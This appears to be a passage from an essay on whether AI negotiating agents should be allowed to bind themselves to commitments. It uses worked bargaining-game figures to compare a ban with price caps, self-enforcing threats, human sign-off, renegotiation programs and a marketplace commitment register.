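In ordinary bargaining, a user with a good alternative loses little if their agent cannot bind itself. If the buyer can get an equally good product elsewhere for 60, a seller bound to 95 loses the sale. The buyer gains 40 by buying from the rival, so it would want to carry out its threat to go there anyway. Users lose most when they depend on a single supplier. Even then, the benefit of binding may be modest. When the buyer didn't know the seller's cost, the best final offer raised the buyer's average gain only from 25 to 26.7.

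Users can bind themselves in other ways. A company could leave a deposit that it forfeits if it pays more than 45, and then send an agent that can't bind itself. This reduces both what the company loses under a ban and what the ban achieves. If both sides use deposits, they are back in the game where 69% of deals fail. The gain of 30 each depends on principals, as well as their agents, finding it difficult to bind themselves, and large companies with lawyers would find it easier than most consumers.

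A ban would also remove some useful commitments. Leskelä points out that the ability to commit makes agreements more stable as well as threats more effective. An agent might bind itself to cooperate, at some sacrifice, if the other agent has done the same. Each side could then accept a deal that would otherwise leave it open to being cheated.

Finally, the calculation for the buyer and seller depends on neither being able to see the other's choice. Better verification would prevent many double commitments without a ban, though it would also reward whoever commits first.

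### Rules short of a ban

A designer could allow *only self-enforcing threats*, meaning those the user would gain by carrying out. The agent could threaten to leave, to sue over a worthwhile claim, or to cut off an intruder. In the game above, its user would gain the same as under a blanket incapacity: 5 against a bound seller and 30 against an unbound one. Unlike the incapacity, this rule also excludes bluffs. To apply it, the agent needs to know what its user would gain by following through. The customer who would lose $280 by suing couldn't have the agent threaten a lawsuit unless an insurer or a lawyer had agreed to bear the cost. Users could enter false figures, but the record of what they entered would make it easier to hold them responsible.

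Another possibility is to let an agent bind itself only to acts its principal is entitled to do, and to cap what it can demand. Suppose the usual market price is 70 and no agent may bind itself to a price more than 10% away from it. A bound buyer then pays at most 63, and a bound seller takes at least 77. Each side binds 23% of the time, about 5% of deals fail, and the average gain is 28.4. A user whose agent can't bind itself still gains 23 when dealing with a bound seller, instead of 5. The cap keeps most of the benefit of a shared ban, and because demands are smaller, anyone who breaks away from the rule has less to gain.

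The cap is harder to set for a unique item with no market price. The rule also does little for customers of the pricing programs, because sellers are normally entitled to cut their prices, and competition depends on them doing so.

A third rule would require *the principal's signature on each commitment*. Bichler and colleagues mention commerce agents that prepare price changes for a human operator to approve, and an agent could do the same with commitments. This would catch many accidental or malicious commitments and identify a person responsible for each one. It wouldn't stop two people from signing incompatible limits, and it is slow. At two minutes per signature, 10,000 purchases a day would take more than 330 hours to sign, and people who sign that many documents soon stop reading them. The requirement makes more sense for large commitments, with a cap for small ones.

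The last option is to leave *room to renegotiate*. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe programs that can read each other and work as follows:

1. Each program has a default demand and a rule for improving on a failed negotiation.
2. If both programs are willing to renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would produce.
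3. If the result is wasteful and both rules lead to the same improvement, they adopt it.
4. Otherwise, each follows its default.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the two sides believe, each side will be willing to renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient deal. In the buyer's game, that payoff is 5.

But such a rescue can change how people bargain in the first place. Suppose two bound sides can still complete a late deal that leaves each with 5. If they kept binding five times in six, their average gain would rise from 9.2 to 12.6. But binding now carries no risk, because a buyer who meets a bound seller gets 5 whether or not the buyer is bound. Both sides therefore always bind, and their average gain falls to 5. In this game, the rescue makes both sides better off only if it gives each more than about 9.2.

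The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and suggests that agents agree to such a rescue only if the other side's demands are no higher than they would have been without it. This condition is difficult to verify. A generous rescue also leaves out users whose agents cannot bind themselves. If two bound sides always end up with 30 each, every agent that can bind itself will do so, and a user whose agent can't will get 5 every time.

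A marketplace could instead prevent the clash by refusing to register a second commitment that conflicts with the first. Every deal would then go through. To avoid rewarding the fastest agent, it could draw lots between commitments that arrive within the same minute, which would give each side 30 on average. Leskelä considers a more ambitious arbitrator, an AI system that is far more capable than the agents and verifies their intentions, but isn't sure the gains would cover the cost of running it. A simple register would be much cheaper, and in this game it would save the two sides nearly 42 per negotiation.
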